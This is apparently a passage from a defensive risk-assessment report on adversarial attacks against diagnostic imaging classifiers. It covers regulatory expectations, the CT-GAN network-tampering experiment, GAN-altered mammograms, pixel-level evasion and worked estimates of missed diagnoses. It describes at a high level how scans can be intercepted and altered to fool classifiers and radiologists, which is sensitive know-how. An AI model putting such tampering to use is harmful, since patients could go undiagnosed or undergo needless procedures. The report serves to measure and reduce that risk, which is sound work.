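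This works well for random faults, because maintenance records show how often they occur. Suppose a hospital group has 20 X-ray detectors, and each develops a new dead element about once every two years. Each fault affects 200 X-rays before someone corrects it, so about 2,000 X-rays a year are affected. If the random-fault error rate is one in 100,000, the group can expect 0.02 wrong classifications a year, or one every 50 years. If readers catch three quarters of these errors, they miss one every 200 years. These are averages, and a fault at a weak pixel could cause several errors in one week.

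Attacks have no comparable records. In its February 2026 guidance on device cybersecurity, the FDA says that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling. It asks manufacturers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could exploit a weakness. It also recommends that they assess security risks separately from the ISO 14971 safety assessment and state how they carry those risks over into the safety assessment.

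The guidance also recommends that manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile and assume that an attacker can alter the data passing through them. For an image in transit, this means setting the first two probabilities in the chain to 1. Before a product goes on sale, the manufacturer can either assume the worst case for exploitability or justify a milder assessment. If a tester exploits a weakness, the FDA expects real attackers to become more able to do so over the device's lifetime.

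*CT-GAN* (2019) reports an experiment that provides evidence of exploitability. With a hospital's permission, researchers hid a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. Installing it took 30 seconds. They then scanned a medical dummy and confirmed that they could intercept and manipulate the images. The experiment does not show how often criminals do the same, but it shows that the second step in the chain was easy at that hospital.

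A robustness test adds evidence about the third step. The assessor should report what the attack needed as well as how often it worked. A 33% success rate is more worrying if the attacker needed only 10,000 queries than if they needed a full copy of the network.

### What regulators ask about adversarial inputs

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI device. It was still a draft in October 2026, but the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

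The draft's cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", in which an attacker crafts or modifies inputs to make a model misclassify them. The FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks on incoming data as possible controls, and asks companies to explain how they manage any resulting loss of accuracy. At a minimum, it wants penetration testing, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz testing, which feeds the software malformed inputs.

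Either test could miss a fragile classifier. An X-ray with five altered pixels is still a well-formed file, so software could handle every malformed file correctly and misdiagnose that X-ray. The section sets no perturbation budget or maximum error rate, so a company that wants to show resistance to evasion has to add an attack suited to its threat statement and justify its choice of budget.

FDA guidance is not binding, but US law has required makers of internet-capable devices to submit cybersecurity information since March 2023. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises manufacturers, describes a "dramatic increase" in the agency's cybersecurity questions about AI devices. Its examples concern data control and data poisoning, so they do not show that reviewers now routinely ask for robust accuracy.

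In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them where appropriate. The article also requires resilience to faults and errors, so it covers stuck pixels as well as deliberate attacks. Like the FDA draft, it gives no numerical threshold.

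An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. Systems for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates must comply from 2 August 2028. The later date normally applies to diagnostic classifiers, because they count as medical devices and usually need approval from an outside body before sale. However, the Act's list includes triage of emergency patients, so the supplier of a classifier used for this should check whether the earlier date applies.

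The law may change again, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would not apply to them directly. Manufacturers should check the proposal's status before planning around 2028.

### Whether readers catch the error

The fourth step in the chain depends on the people who read the scans. Two experiments have tested radiologists on tampered images, but in both the tampering changed the visible signs of disease, which is a different threat from changing a few pixels.

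In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a program that learns to produce realistic images, to insert cancer into healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The altered images fooled a classifier in 251 of the 363 cases it had read correctly (69.1%). Removing cancer worked on 42 of 44 images and inserting it on 209 of 319. The classifier was weak even before the tampering, having missed 30 of 74 cancers.

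Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Next they studied 100 originals beside their altered versions and repeated the test on new images. The table gives the share of images that each radiologist identified correctly.

| Years of experience | Altered images, before training | Real images, before training | Altered images, after training | Real images, after training |
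|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 100% | 51% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 94% | 70% | 95% |
| Under 1 | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

Training clearly helped one radiologist, who then recognised more altered images and almost as many real ones as before. The radiologist with 13 years' experience also caught more altered images, but only by becoming more suspicious of every image. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting alterations.

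Zhou and colleagues' argument that false alarms about real images may be acceptable is doubtful when tampering is rare. If one mammogram in 1,000 is altered, the radiologist who performed best before training would flag about 60 real images in every 1,000, and only about one flagged image in 85 would be altered.

The *CT-GAN* experiment measured diagnoses, which is closer to what a risk assessment needs. Three radiologists read 80 lung scans without knowing that 60 had been tampered with. They reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with inserted tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. On untouched scans, they found the cancer in 29 of 30 readings and raised no false alarms in 30 readings of scans without cancer.

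The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. According to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021), the misdiagnosis rate fell to 60% for inserted tumours and 87% for removed ones. *CT-GAN* gives 70% and 90%, apparently because its averages include an AI model that misdiagnosed every altered scan. With three radiologists each reading five scans of each kind, 60% and 87% are 9 and 13 of 15 readings. The warning probably helped with inserted tumours, but there is no sign that it helped with removed ones.

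Cruder tampering was easier to spot. When the team pasted tumours from other scans into ten healthy ones, a radiologist identified all ten as fake, but also labelled three of ten genuine scans as fake.

#### Why pixel attacks are different

If a program erases a tumour from an image, a radiologist cannot see it. A five-pixel attack leaves the tumour visible and makes only the classifier's answer wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an expert may easily catch such an attack, because the classifier's answer does not match the image. Similarly, the clinician in Pal and colleagues' study kept the same interpretation for most of the redrawn X-rays.

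However, a reader who sees the disease may still dismiss it if they trust the software more than their own eyes, a tendency known as automation bias. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that software which does not explain its answers may make this bias worse. The risk is greatest for small or faint findings, because a reader who is already unsure has more reason to defer to the classifier.

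A hospital could directly measure how many of a classifier's errors carry over into radiologists' diagnoses. It could adapt the design of *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, in which ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, each blurred to a different degree for each reader, and decided whether each breast showed cancer. To test an attack instead of blurring, the hospital would show some radiologists a pixel-altered scan with the classifier's wrong answer, show others the same scan with the right answer or none, and compare their diagnoses.

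### Assisting, sorting and deciding alone

The same classifier error has different consequences depending on the classifier's job.

A classifier that assists a radiologist causes harm only if the radiologist accepts its mistake. Hospitals can make this less likely by having the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the classifier's answer.

A triage classifier sets the order in which the radiologist reads scans. If it misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray goes to the back of the queue. The radiologist may still recognise the problem, but perhaps hours later. The assessor therefore needs to know how long low-priority scans wait, as well as how accurate the radiologists are.

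When a classifier is used without human review, nobody looks at the scans it clears, so nearly every error affects care. Problems may also take longer to find. The FDA draft notes that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a device is part of a highly automated process.

The agency is considering a similar distinction for devices that use generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper it issued on 18 August (FDA, 2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Both criteria are just as useful for a classifier, and a robustness test doesn't measure either of them.

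### Missed disease and false alarms

Tsai and colleagues asked a chest physician whether their one-pixel attacks mattered in practice. The physician was concerned only about errors in which the classifier labels a diseased scan as normal. If the classifier labels a healthy patient as diseased, or names the wrong disease, the patient will probably have more tests, which will probably correct the mistake. The physician added that doctors look at several images of each patient and consult medical records, so one altered image may have little effect.

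This is a good reason to report missed disease separately. It is also reassuring about most of that study's X-ray and retinal collections, where one-pixel attacks rarely made the classifier label diseased images as normal. It is less reassuring when an attacker has access to the archive and can alter every view of a patient, and it does not apply to a classifier that decides alone.

The argument also depends on extra tests being harmless. The radiologists in the *CT-GAN* experiment judged that a third of the inserted tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. Those tumours looked real, and a pixel attack's false alarms would not, but some would still get past human review. A dishonest clinic that profits from unnecessary procedures would use the attack specifically to produce false alarms.

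False alarms can also far outnumber missed cases, because most people who attend screening are healthy. Suppose someone alters 1,000 scans, of which 990 are healthy and 10 show disease. The attack succeeds on 60% of the healthy scans and 10% of the diseased ones. Readers catch 90% of the false alarms and 75% of the missed cases.

| | Healthy scans | Diseased scans |
|---|---|---|
| Altered | 990 | 10 |
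| Classifier errors | 594 | 1 |
| Errors that readers do not catch | 59 | 0.25 |

Missed disease would account for most of the total harm only if it did about 240 times as much harm per patient as a false alarm. It might if the disease is an aggressive cancer and the false alarm leads to one extra scan, but probably not if the false alarm leads to surgery. In a triage system, false alarms can also delay treatment for people who are ill. Twelve healthy X-rays wrongly marked urgent, at five minutes each, could keep a patient with a collapsed lung waiting for an extra hour.

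### Fifty altered scans

Suppose an attacker alters 50 scans that show disease and that the classifier would otherwise read correctly. In an earlier test on diseased scans, the same attack succeeded on 60 of 180, which gives a 95% interval of 26.9% to 40.5%. The hospital has no measurement of how many errors its readers catch, and assumes a figure between 60% and 90%. The expected number of missed diagnoses is

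$$\text{missed} = 50 \times \text{attack success rate} \times (1 - \text{share caught by readers})$$

The lowest estimate is 50 × 0.269 × 0.1 = 1.3, and the highest is 50 × 0.405 × 0.4 = 8.1.

Most of this range comes from uncertainty about how many errors readers miss. From the low end to the high end, the attack success rate rises by a factor of 1.5, while the share of errors that readers miss rises by a factor of 4. The estimate runs from 1.7 to 6.7 missed diagnoses with the success rate fixed at 33%, but only from 3.4 to 5.1 with the readers fixed at 75%. Attacking another thousand scans would therefore improve the estimate much less than a modest study of the hospital's own radiologists.

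The classifier's role matters even more than the readers' exact accuracy:

| Role of the classifier | Expected result for the 50 patients |
|---|---|
| Assists a reader | 1.3 to 8.1 missed diagnoses |
| Sorts the queue | 13 to 20 delayed readings, including 1.3 to 8.1 missed diagnoses |
| Decides alone | 13 to 20 missed diagnoses |

The second row assumes that readers catch the same share of errors when they finally reach the scan.

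These are expected numbers, and the actual count would vary by chance. At the low end, the attack has about a one-in-four chance of causing no missed diagnoses. At the high end, anywhere from 3 to 13 missed diagnoses would be unsurprising.

Two mistakes could put the true figure outside the range. The first is to use a success rate that mixes healthy and diseased scans. In the earlier example of such a mix, the rate for missed disease was only 15%. Using its interval of 8.8% to 24.4% would lower the estimate to between 0.4 and 4.9 missed diagnoses.

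The second mistake is to assume that readers are equally good at catching every error. Suppose 25 scans show obvious disease and 25 show subtle disease. The attack succeeds on 10% of the obvious cases and 56% of the subtle ones, while readers catch 95% of the errors on obvious cases and 55% on subtle ones. Using the averages, 33% and 75%, gives 4.1 missed diagnoses. Calculating the two groups separately gives 6.4, because the scans that fool the classifier are often hard for people too. A reader study should therefore include scans on which the attack succeeded, not just a random selection.

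The scenario also assumes that patients are harmed only through a missed diagnosis, and it doesn't specify how severe that harm would be. A missed collapsed lung may be fatal within hours, whereas a missed small nodule may be found on the next scan without having harmed the patient. A clinician has to judge the severity for each disease.

The calculation does not give an annual probability of harm, because it assumes that someone has already altered 50 scans. The hospital could expect 1.3 to 8.1 missed diagnoses a year if that happened every year, but only 0.0013 to 0.0081 if it happened once in a thousand years. Keen reports that there are no published data on successful attacks on radiology departments, so the assessor has no basis for choosing between these rates. The assessor can still tell the hospital how many missed diagnoses 50 altered scans would probably cause, how much access and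 skill the attack would take, and which safeguard would prevent the most harm.
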